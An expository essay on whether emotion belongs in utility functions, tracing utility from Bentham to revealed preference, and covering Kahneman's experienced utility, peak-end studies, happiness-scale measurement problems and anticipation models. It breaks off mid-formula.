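# Emotion in utility functions: are value models that include feeling more plausible than classical utilitarian accounts of welfare?

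## What does it mean to put emotion into a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists write utility functions to describe what people choose, while moral philosophers have used the same idea to describe how well people's lives go. Whether feelings belong in the function depends on which of these it is meant to describe. People have conflated the two for about as long as economists have used the word "utility".

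### From pleasure to choice

In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham used the word more narrowly, to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. On his account, something serves a person's interest when it adds to the sum of her pleasures or reduces the sum of her pains, and a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests.

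Bentham held that pleasure and pain, which he called "sovereign masters", both set the standard for what people ought to do and cause what they actually do. The second claim, called psychological hedonism, is a theory of motivation, and a person can reject it while keeping pleasure and pain as the standard. Bentham later came to doubt his own term "utility", complaining in a note of 1822 that it does not bring pleasure and pain to mind as clearly as "happiness" does.

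*'Utility'* (Broome, 1999) traces how economists changed the word's meaning. William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition, an object's tendency to produce good, into economics in the 1870s and declared that it perfectly expressed the word's economic meaning. After Jevons, "utility" came to mean the good itself, so that a person's utility was her own good. Later economists added another meaning.

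Jevons and his younger contemporary Francis Edgeworth still thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Muramatsu recounts in *The death and resurrection of 'economics with psychology'* that Jevons used this idea to explain prices, arguing that each further unit of a good adds less pleasure than the one before. Edgeworth went further and held that one could equate an amount of one being's pleasure with an amount of another's. But nobody had an instrument to measure pleasure. In the first edition of his book, Jevons denied that anyone could measure utility, and he and his contemporaries instead estimated it from the money a buyer spends.

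Money does not help much in comparing two people's utility. Quiggin (2002) points out that nobody can show that two people on similar incomes get the same additional utility from the same rise in income. Levy and Peart (2016) open *The Inscrutability of the Mind* with an older passage, which says that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that no one would ever find out if the difference applied equally to everything the two people felt.

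Meanwhile, psychologists were attacking the theory that people act only to gain pleasure and avoid pain. William James found no evidence for it, and some economists, embarrassed by the association, wanted a theory that did not need this claim. Muramatsu says these two problems only partly explain what followed. The earlier economics drew on the theoretical and experimental psychology of its day, as Bruni and Sugden (2007) point out in *The road not taken*, so the change was not simply science replacing guesswork.

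The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found a way round both problems around 1900. An economist who knows which combinations of bread and wine a person regards as equally good can draw a curve through each such set and number the curves so that preferred ones get higher numbers. The numbers then describe her choices, and he has not had to ask what she feels. Hicks and Allen showed in 1934 that only the order of the numbers matters. An economist who labels five successive positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could equally have written 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, because nothing in the person's behaviour favours one series over the other. Economists call utility of this kind ordinal. The jump from 9 to 16 is larger than the jump from 1 to 4, but that does not mean it is a bigger gain in pleasure.

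Paul Samuelson tried in 1938 to remove the remaining psychology. He began with observed choices and required only consistency, meaning that a person whose choices reveal a preference for one bundle over another never reveals the opposite preference. Robbins (1932) had also based the theory of value on the fact that people can order their preferences. He thought this fact was so familiar from daily life that it needed no experimental proof.

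In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced utility numbers that carry more information than a ranking, deriving them from choices between gambles. For example, a woman might prefer a week in Rome to a week at home, and a week at home to a week in hospital. An economist can assign 1 to Rome and 0 to hospital. If she is indifferent between staying at home for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Rome and a 40 per cent chance of hospital, then home gets 0.6. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, describes her preferences just as well. The 0.6 reflects her attitude to a gamble and does not measure how pleasant her week at home would be.

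This gave economists an exact theory that assumed very little about the mind, but it also left the word "utility" ambiguous. Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use it both for a person's good and for a representation of her preferences, which encourages them to assume that whatever she prefers is better for her. Some of them may believe this on philosophical grounds, but the mathematics does not establish it.

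### The two toasters

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. They illustrated the difference with an example they credit to the economist Paul Romer.

A man with severe amnesia has two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him, but their experienced utility differs considerably.

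Kahneman and colleagues aimed the example at two arguments that economists commonly gave for ignoring experienced utility. The first was that nobody can observe another person's feelings. But an onlooker in that kitchen has decent evidence of pain, and psychologists routinely study how loud a noise seems to a listener, which is as private as how a shock feels. The second was that choices already provide all the necessary information, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. But the shock doesn't affect the amnesiac's choices, so those choices provide no information about it.

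An economist could reply that the man lacks information, and that he would use the other toaster if somebody told him about the left-hand one. That is fair, but it gives up the claim that observed choices are enough, since the economist is now appealing to a choice the man never makes. The example also doesn't settle why the shock is bad for him. It may be bad because it hurts, or because he would want to avoid it if he knew. He is an extreme case, but Kahneman and colleagues claim that people with ordinary memories also choose in ways that fail to maximise their experienced utility. That claim needs support from real experiments.

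### Feelings, welfare and reward

Affect is felt experience that is pleasant or unpleasant. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, on a scale that includes a neutral point. Emotions and moods are both forms of affect. An emotion is usually a fairly short response to something in particular, such as fear of a dog or anger at a driver, and it tends to come with bodily changes and an urge to act. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. The difference between affect in general and a particular emotion matters for modelling. Fear and anger may be equally unpleasant, but a frightened person tends to back away while an angry one tends to step forward. A utility function that contains only valence would assign them the same value, which may be adequate for measuring how bad the moment is but would predict the person's next action rather poorly.

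Subjective well-being is self-reported well-being. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists the components that psychologists commonly use: frequent positive affect, infrequent negative affect, and satisfaction with life. The first two are reports of feeling and make up the affective part. Life satisfaction is cognitive because it is a person's judgement about her life. The feelings and the judgement can differ. For example, the parent of a newborn may be exhausted and anxious for most of the day and still judge that life is going very well.

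Hedonism about welfare holds that a life goes well for a person to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The preference theory holds that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires or preferences are satisfied. Suppose a mother wants her son to prosper, and he emigrates and does so, but she never hears about it. A preference theorist can count his success as good for her, but a hedonist cannot, because it never affects her experience.

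In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome defines utilitarianism as the view that one should do whatever brings about the greatest amount of good. Classical utilitarians, including Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took that good to be pleasure minus pain, added up over everyone. So a hedonist about welfare, who thinks that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, need not be a utilitarian. She can still hold that she must keep a promise when breaking it would produce a little more pleasure.

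The machine learning terms "reward function" and "value function" are easy to confuse with "utility function". In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the reward function gives the score the program receives for a state or an action. The value function estimates the reward still to come. For example, a chess program might get a reward of 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other move. Its value function would then estimate how promising a position is in the middle of the game. A utility function, by contrast, ranks outcomes and need not play any part in learning.

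Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, likens such a program to a utilitarian who judges each act by the pleasure it yields, because both maximise a quantity and rely on a signal to find it. They are similar only in form, since a designer can define a reward without making it pleasant to receive, and a program can maximise its own reward without adding up the good of everyone affected.

### Where a feeling can enter

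A woman who is afraid of flying is deciding whether to visit her sister abroad. A theory of her decision can include her fear in four different ways.

Emotion can be part of her welfare itself. The hours of dread on the plane then make her life go worse simply because they are unpleasant, and the pleasure of the visit makes it go better. Hedonists see it this way, as did Bentham, who would have counted the sister's pleasure in the same sum. The feelings of everyone the decision affects matter here, whether or not anybody considered them when deciding.

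Her fear can instead be an argument of a utility function, meaning one of the inputs from which the function computes its number. In the simplest version, an economist writes U(x) = m(x) + b·f(x). Here m(x) is the value of the material results of option x, such as the fare and the days off work, f(x) is how she expects to feel, and b is the weight of that feeling, which the economist estimates from her choices. If b is zero, the function ignores her feelings. Models of regret and disappointment, which Muramatsu counts among the early attempts to bring psychology back into economics, take this general approach. The function still represents decision utility, even though one of its inputs is a feeling.

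Third, fear may be the mechanism that produces the choice. She has weighed everything and bought the ticket, but at the gate she panics and goes home. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal and pain as a "stop" signal, which regulate what an organism does in its present situation. The feeling that matters here is the one she has while acting, which may differ from any she predicted. If her choices were regular enough, an economist could still summarise them with a utility function that includes only distances and fares. So evidence that emotion drives choice does not show that the function must contain an emotion term.

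Finally, the emotion could belong to whoever judges her. Her brother hears that she turned back and is indignant. A theory of moral judgement may give his indignation a role, and Aliman and Kester include the evaluator's own mental state in the framework they propose for artificial intelligence. Bentham resisted using such a reaction as the standard of right and wrong. He thought it despotic if one man's sentiment binds everybody else, and if each man's sentiment is a standard only for himself, the same act can be right and wrong at once. He accepted that judges have feelings, and described the principle of utility itself as a sentiment of approval. But on his account it is approval of an act's tendency to promote happiness, so the judge's own pleasure or distress counts as one person's among many.

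Classical utilitarianism already defines welfare entirely in terms of feeling, so "emotion-inclusive" is a poor name for its opposite. A theory that also counted achievement or the satisfaction of preferences would give feelings a smaller share of welfare than Bentham did. The later economic theory, in which utility represents choice, can do without feeling altogether. Critics who want more emotion in the classical view must therefore mean something more specific, perhaps finer distinctions between feelings than a single scale of pleasure allows, a better account of motivation, or some authority for the feelings of the person who judges.

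### What "scientifically plausible" could mean

A model that includes emotion could be plausible because it predicts choices, but economists have disagreed about whether prediction is enough. In a passage that Muramatsu quotes, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage held that it does not matter whether people really calculate expected utilities, so long as the theory predicts accurately enough. Half a century later, Matthew Rabin wanted the assumptions to be as psychologically realistic as possible. By Friedman and Savage's test, an emotion term is justified only if it improves the predictions, whereas Rabin would also welcome one that correctly describes how people decide.

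In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais found choices that a term for emotion could help explain. Many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If u(5) and u(1) are the utilities of the two prizes and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). The second requires that u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). No pair of utilities meets both conditions. A modeller can account for both preferences by adding a term for disappointment, on the assumption that missing a nearly certain million hurts more than losing on a long shot.

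Even if the repaired model predicted every such choice, we still wouldn't know whether people who take the certain million end up better off, or whether the disappointment they avoid should count as much in assessing their welfare as it does in their decision. A model can also correctly predict that the amnesiac will use the two toasters equally often while leaving out the pain that one of them causes him.

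A model that includes emotion could also succeed by predicting moral judgements. If people condemn a harmless act because it disgusts them, a model with a term for disgust will predict their judgements better than one that counts only pleasures and pains. Better predictions wouldn't show that the act is wrong or makes anyone's life worse, so a classical utilitarian could accept them and still think the judgements are mistaken.

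The model may also measure something that matters, which is both a scientific and an ethical requirement. Researchers can test whether a scale of valence is reliable and whether it agrees with other signs of pleasure and distress, but no such test can establish that valence is what makes a life go well. Kahneman and colleagues apply their own theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already identified experienced utility as a relevant criterion, and they do not claim that this covers every human outcome. Governments need to make the same judgement when they evaluate policy. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) explores whether they could appraise policies by what people experience instead of what people prefer. A better way of recording experience would not by itself determine which standard a government should use.

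Facts about choice can still bear on the ethical question, because some arguments about welfare have factual premises. An economist might treat choices as a guide to pleasure because he assumes people choose what will feel best to them. If experiments refute that assumption, he loses his reason for relying on choices. A preference theorist does not need the assumption, because she holds that getting what one wants is good in itself. Evidence that people often want things that fail to please them therefore does not undermine her theory of welfare.

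## Can momentary feelings be added up into a measure of welfare?

An operation or a holiday consists of many moments, some of which feel much better than others, so judging the whole by how it feels requires a rule for combining them. Kahneman and colleagues proposed one in 1997, in the same paper as the two-toasters example. In their theory, the feelings of the person who lives through an outcome constitute how good or bad it is for her, whether or not they explain what she chooses.

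### From moments to a total

The theory starts from instant utility, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of one moment. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel during the experience. The scale needs a recognisable zero, a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which Kahneman and colleagues compare with neutral temperature. A person who keeps one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water will eventually say that neither hand feels hot or cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ, and Kahneman and colleagues think pleasure and pain have a similar fixed point.

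A temporally extended outcome is a set of one or more episodes that do not overlap in time. It can be a single medical procedure, or a safari in Kenya together with the evenings when the traveller later shows her slides. Plotting her instant utility against time gives a utility profile. A researcher can join several profiles end to end and leave out the gaps between episodes, because in this theory the date of a feeling does not affect its value.

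Kahneman and colleagues then propose three axioms for ranking profiles by their total utility. First, adding a neutral stretch to a profile leaves its total unchanged, so an hour of feeling nothing after the dentist makes the visit neither better nor worse. Second, raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Third, replacing part of a profile with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. This third axiom implies separability, which means that if one morning is better than another, it remains better whatever the afternoon feels like.

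Given a technical assumption about continuity, they prove that these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by

T = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to the neutral feeling. To see roughly why, divide a day into n equal intervals, with n at least three, and suppose that instant utility is constant within each. Separability means that the value of the day has the form V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where x₁ is the level in the first interval and each interval may have its own function. By the first axiom, however, an hour of pain followed by neutral hours has the same total as neutral hours followed by that hour of pain. The functions must therefore all be the same, and with finer and finer intervals the sum becomes an integral.

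Total utility is therefore time-neutral: it depends on how long a person spends at each level of feeling, not on the order. Economists usually allow a decision-maker to discount the future, since she chooses at a particular date and later outcomes matter less to her then. Total utility is not assessed from any particular date, so a hangover counts in full even though it comes after the party. This is why Kahneman and colleagues think the rule suits the evaluation of self-destructive habits.

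The function v is needed because ratings may be only ordinal, so a pain of 6 need not be twice as bad as a pain of 3. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, explains how durations can show how much worse one rating is than another. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then v(−5) must be twice v(−3). A fourth axiom states that instant utility already comes in equal units. If it holds, v is a straight line and the total is the area between the curve of instant utility over time and the zero line. In 1881, Edgeworth imagined a machine that would draw this curve continuously.

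### Two episodes of pain

Suppose a man rates his pain from 0 to 10 every five minutes, and each rating holds for five minutes. He rates one episode 2, 5 and 8, and another 2, 5, 8 and 4.

| | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total pain (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Average over the whole episode | 5 | 4.75 |

The longer episode has a lower average of peak and end, but its total pain is greater for any choice of v, because it contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of pain. Most comparisons are less secure because they depend on v. For example, if ratings are taken at face value, five minutes at 8 total 40 and fifteen minutes at 4 total 60, so the longer episode is worse. But if an 8 is four times as bad as a 4, the shorter episode is worse.

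In 1992, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people series like these and told them the numbers came from someone exposed to, for example, loud drilling. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that people judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The average of peak and end accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in their judgements, and duration for only 3 per cent more.

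### What people remember

People seem to judge their own experiences in much the same way. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed viewers sixteen short, plotless films, half of them pleasant (a coral reef) and half unpleasant (an amputation). Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long version of about two minutes, and each viewer saw half the films in the short version and the rest in the long one. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt while watching, and afterwards rated how much pleasure or displeasure each film gave them overall.

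Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of peak and end correlated with these later ratings at .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With peak and end controlled for, duration correlated with the ratings at only .06 and −.02. Viewers might have taken "overall" to mean the most extreme moment, so in a second study people ranked the unpleasant clips for a videotape meant to distress its audience as little as possible. Duration made no difference to those rankings either. Psychologists call the reliance on peak and end the peak-end rule, and the disregard for length duration neglect.

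Both patterns appeared among patients at a Toronto hospital who rated their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the total pain correlated at .67 with the average of peak and end pain, but at only .03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the pain instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates predicted the patients' later ratings about as well (.71). Even the doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to the procedure's length.

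Patients with different endings may differ in other ways too, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, assigned the endings at random. For half of the 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but, for most people, less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. Staff learned each patient's assignment only at the final stage, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. Patients with the added ending reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 on a ten-point scale, against 4.9 for the others. Over a median of about five years, 53 per cent of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance,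 and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings.

The trial is weaker evidence of faulty memory than it appears. The added ending lengthened the procedure by less than a minute on average, and the patients who received it happened to report slightly less pain earlier on. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for these patients and 99 for the other group, a reasonable estimate of total pain because intensity and duration were uncorrelated. The two groups therefore suffered about equally, so the milder memories of the patients who received the added ending do not show that they overlooked a larger total.

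The cold-water experiment of Kahneman and colleagues avoids this problem because each person went through both versions. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree, which still hurt. The order of the trials varied between students. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell towards the end and five of the other eleven.

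In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. The samples are small, and about a third of participants chose the short trial, but a person trying only to minimise his pain would never choose the long one. Just over half of the original 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, and these judgements were largely unrelated to their choices. Kahneman and colleagues infer that people can often recall duration but do not attend to it. When Varey and Kahneman let people compare a long and a short profile side by side, almost everyone picked the short one.

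*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. Peak and end correlated with later evaluations at .58, and duration had essentially no effect. But the simple average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated more strongly with later evaluations (.56) than either the peak (.44) or the final minutes (.33) did separately. So people may remember fairly well how intense an experience was on average. They would still make the cold-water choice, because an average ignores duration too. In the table above, someone who remembered the average perfectly would also prefer the longer episode.

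The peak-end rule also has limits. In a 2008 study of students on holiday, Simon Kemp and colleagues found that happiness at the peak and at the end did not stand out as predictors of how happy the students remembered being. Happiness on the most memorable or unusual day predicted it better. In 2009, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that people do take account of duration when an experience is familiar, such as a ringing telephone or their own commute. Most of the original experiments involved brief, unfamiliar episodes that people endured or watched passively, and none mixed pleasure with pain.

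### When is a memory mistaken?

Kahneman and colleagues called the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. The students named no advantage that made the extra half-minute of pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. Most students also said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. In fact it caused more in total, although the average was lower for anyone whose pain eased at the end.

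In other cases, a better memory can be worth some pain. Remembering is itself an experience, and the theory already includes it, since the slide shows count as part of the safari. A memory can also change what a person does next. Redelmeier and colleagues found that 45 per cent of patients who ranked the colonoscopy worst in a list of unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it least bad. If an uncomfortable extra minute makes a patient more willing to return, and her doctor then catches a cancer early, the minute may well increase total utility over her life.

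Kahneman and Sugden raised a harder objection to their own approach. A person may think of her life as a growing stock of good and bad memories, and the plan that gives her the most happiness over time may not give her the best memories. Mitrouchev develops this objection into a proposal to base welfare on remembered utility instead, and notes that Kahneman himself came to doubt whether people want to be happy from moment to moment. But the man with two toasters never remembers the shock, so on this view it would not be bad for him at all. It seems more plausible that the shock is bad when it happens, and that good memories are worth having as well.

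### Feelings that depend on earlier events

Mitrouchev also challenges separability, with the example of John, who likes football and beer. If John plays first, he enjoys the game at a level of 6 and the beer afterwards at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer gives him 5 and playing on a full stomach gives him −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that the order matters. But the separability axiom is about the order of feelings, and in this example reordering the activities changes the feelings themselves. Kahneman and colleagues had already accepted that the appeal of a strenuous walk depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, and they require instant utility to include all such after-effects.

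A real counterexample would need two days that contain the same feelings for the same lengths of time but in a different order, with one day clearly better for the person. Some people think that a life that improves is better than one that declines through the same feelings in reverse. A hedonist could reply that these people are imagining extra hope in the first life and extra regret in the second, so the feelings would differ.

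This defence of the axiom makes welfare harder to measure in practice. If football is worth 6 on one afternoon and −3 on another, a planner has to measure the whole afternoon under each arrangement, because he cannot add a fixed number for football to one for beer. If the after-effects last longer, he may have to measure years. A wedding affects the months before it and some of the decades after it, so its contribution is the difference between a life with it and the same life without it, and nobody can observe both. Mitrouchev suggests that separability is a safer assumption for events that are far apart in time and wants to include this distance in the theory. Distance probably helps, but it cannot guarantee independence, since a bereavement may affect how events feel many years later.

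The fixed zero is another difficulty. Mitrouchev imagines someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as much. Kahneman and colleagues could say that tuna has moved closer to neutral while neutral has stayed where it was, but it is hard to check that her neutral today feels the same as her neutral ten years ago. Small errors accumulate. If her zero is off by one point, the total is off by 1 for a one-minute episode and by 60 for an hour-long one. Kahneman and colleagues concede that their assumption of a constant scale is likely to fail in extreme cases, such as comparing a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

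Time neutrality is easier to defend. Mitrouchev describes a man who gives less weight to a bad feeling in the morning, when he has to go to work, than to a good one in the evening, when he plays with his cat. The difference seems to come from the cat rather than the time of day. Mitrouchev counters his own example with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. Anyone who discounts a pain merely because it is ten years away has to explain why that is a better reason.

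### Experience as a standard for policy

Kahneman and Sugden argue for using experienced utility in policy largely because of problems with the usual alternative, which is to ask people what they would pay for a change. Residents asked what they would pay for a quieter street are thinking about noise as they answer, so they tend to exaggerate its importance in their lives, an error known as the focusing illusion. They also underestimate how far they will get used to a change. Their answers therefore reflect mistaken forecasts of their feelings and can be inconsistent with one another.

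Kahneman and Sugden consider measuring feelings more directly with the day reconstruction method, in which respondents divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each one. An economist could then compare the days of people on noisy and quiet streets without asking them what difference the noise makes. This avoids some of the difficulty of isolating episodes, because the economist compares whole days and doesn't have to estimate how much a passing lorry affected any one moment. However, the two groups of residents must be alike in other respects. Dolan and Kahneman make a similar case for medicine in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, arguing that decision utility is unlikely to provide meaningful data on the utility of different experiences.

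An official who accepted all this would still need a reason to override people's choices. Kahneman and colleagues say their findings weaken one argument against paternalism, the claim that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that governments will abuse coercive power are better arguments against it, and neither depends on people choosing well.

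Governments have made little use of such measures. Frijters writes in *Happiness fast and slow* that he knows of no official well-being evaluation of a policy that includes a clear measure of momentary happiness. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* treats experienced utility as at most an indicator of one aspect of well-being, and argues that even this indicator is not straightforward to construct.

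### What the ratings can bear

Adding up feelings across people requires one person's 7 to feel like another's. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks vary with the strength of the stimulus in similar ways across people. They also cite the agreement between patients and observers in the colonoscopy study. Neither finding resolves the old worry that one person may feel everything more intensely than another. Mitrouchev reports that Kahneman later took the cautious position that differences between people's ratings are meaningful when they undergo the same experience, but that ratings of different experiences can only be ranked.

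In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made a related objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Surveys often ask people whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy, and researchers number the answers 1, 2 and 3 and compare group averages. Suppose everyone in one town is pretty happy, while in another town half the people are very happy and half are not too happy. Both towns average 2. But other numberings that keep the answers in the same order give different results. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 5, the second town is ahead by 3 to 2, and if they count as 1, 4 and 5, the first is ahead by 4 to 3.

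More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem. Researchers often assume that the happiness behind people's answers is normally distributed. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2, so A is happier on average. Replacing each person's happiness h with exp(h) keeps everyone in the same order but makes B happier on average. Each group's average becomes exp(mean + variance/2), which is exp(1.5) for A and exp(1.8) for B. Bond and Lang showed that some reversal of this kind is possible whenever the variances differ, and they produced reversals in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

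Le-Yu Chen and colleagues answered that researchers can compare medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however one stretches the scale. This allows some comparisons between groups, but it doesn't provide the sum that a theory of total utility needs. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that many findings would change sign only if people used the scale implausibly unevenly. In 2023 Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times to learn about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, since someone who is clearly very happy chooses "very happy" faster than someone close to the border with "pretty happy". They rejected the usual distributional assumptions in some cases, but overall their evidence fitted the qualitative conclusions of the conventional models.

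In 2022, Kaiser and Andrew Oswald examined whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they later do. They used surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia, with roughly 700,000 observations over four decades. A single number for a person's feelings predicted whether she would later leave her job, partner or neighbourhood, or go to hospital, better than a combined set of economic and social variables did. The relationship was close to linear. Arbitrary numbers could not do this, so people must be using the scales in a fairly orderly way. This does not prove that each step on the scale represents an equal difference in feeling, because the tendency to leave may rise unevenly with misery. Many of the ratings were also judgements of satisfaction, such as with a job or a home, rather than reports of momentary feelings.

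Calculating total utility requires a rule for weighing intensity against duration, such as counting one minute at −5 as equal to two minutes at −3. People who have just been through an episode are poor judges of this trade-off because they tend to ignore how long the episode lasted. People pay much more attention to duration when they see two profiles of intensity over time side by side, so these comparisons are probably a better starting point for calibrating the scale.

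## How are anticipation, regret and guilt written into models of choice?

Total utility measures how an episode feels to the person living through it. Economists who put emotions into models of choice usually want to predict what a person will choose, so they treat her feelings as influences on decision utility. Only some of those feelings also count towards her welfare.

### Expected utility and what it omits

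In the standard theory, a person behaves as if she multiplied the utility of each possible result by its probability, added up the products and chose the option with the highest sum:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose a man's utility from a sum of money is its square root. The expected utility of a coin toss for £100 or nothing is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The utility of £30 for certain is about 5.5, so he takes the £30, even though the toss pays £50 on average.

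The calculation ignores how he would feel while waiting for the coin to land, and whether he would later regret turning down £30. David Bell suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that expected utility theory may appear to fail because describing outcomes only in money leaves out part of what happens to people. For someone prone to regret, getting nothing after turning down £30 is a worse result than getting nothing when there was no such offer. Models with emotion terms include these feelings in the description of each outcome and specify how much they add to or subtract from its value.

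### Savouring and dread

People sometimes save a good bottle of champagne for months or ask the dentist for the first available appointment, although someone who discounts the future should want good things soon and bad things late. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) explained such behaviour by reviving Bentham and Jevons's idea that anticipating something is itself pleasant or unpleasant. He called pleasant anticipation savouring and unpleasant anticipation dread.

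He asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, or to avoid a non-lethal electric shock, after various delays. On average they offered 1.78 times as much for a kiss in three days as for an immediate one, and 1.84 times as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid an immediate one. They discounted gains and losses of money in the usual way. The averages are rough. The three-day figure has a standard error of 0.49, so on its own it is compatible with no effect, though the one-day figure for the kiss (1.59, standard error 0.28) is more precise.

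The students' kisses and shocks were hypothetical. Loewenstein also asked 37 people how much they would need, paid immediately, to spend three hours cleaning hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year's time, and only two asked for less when the job was a year away. The cleaning job was hypothetical too, but in 2006 Gregory Berns and colleagues gave people real shocks and found that some chose a stronger one now over a weaker one later.

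Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, gives a version of the theory simple enough to compute by hand. Utility in each period is

u = v(consumption now) + w(consumption next period),

where w is the pleasure or pain of anticipating what comes next. Suppose a kiss is worth 10 on the day and 3 the day before, a shock is the exact reverse, and each day of delay reduces the present value of any feeling by 10 per cent. The values today are then:

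| Delay | Kiss | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −10 |
| 1 day | 3 + 9 = 12 | −12 |
| 2 days | 2.7 + 8.1 = 10.8 | −10.8 |
| 3 days | 2.4 + 7.3 = 9.7 | −9.7 |

This person would most like to have the kiss tomorrow. She would put off the shock for three days or more if she could, but if it has to come within two days, she wants it now. Loewenstein describes people treating dental appointments the same way. They put them off until a reminder arrives, then ask for the earliest slot.

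His own model runs in continuous time and lets the person savour an event throughout the wait. For a pleasure that lasts for a time L, she prefers some delay to none exactly when

(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

Here r is her ordinary discount rate, α is how vividly she can imagine the event, and δ is how quickly anticipation fades as the event gets further away. For a very brief pleasure the condition reduces to α > r. For a permanent one it becomes α > δ, which is harder to meet because Loewenstein assumes that δ is larger than r. So people should postpone kisses more readily than a move to a better house. They should also get brief, vivid pains over with while putting off lasting losses, such as losing a leg.

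Another of his results fits the model less well. Of 37 students, 84 per cent preferred a French dinner next weekend to one this weekend, with meals at home otherwise. When he added a lobster dinner two weekends away to both options, 57 per cent wanted the French dinner this weekend. Discounted utility theory normally implies that adding the same dinner to both options should not change which one people prefer. Loewenstein argues that looking forward to the lobster already makes next weekend pleasant, so a treat adds more this weekend. But this assumes that extra pleasure counts for less when a person already has some, and the basic model does not include that assumption. The students may instead have liked to spread their treats out.

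### A patient who declines a test

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended this approach to uncertain outcomes. In their theory, what a person believes about the future affects her state of mind now, and she cares about that state as well as about the eventual result. With two periods, one can write

V = a(b) + E[u(x)],

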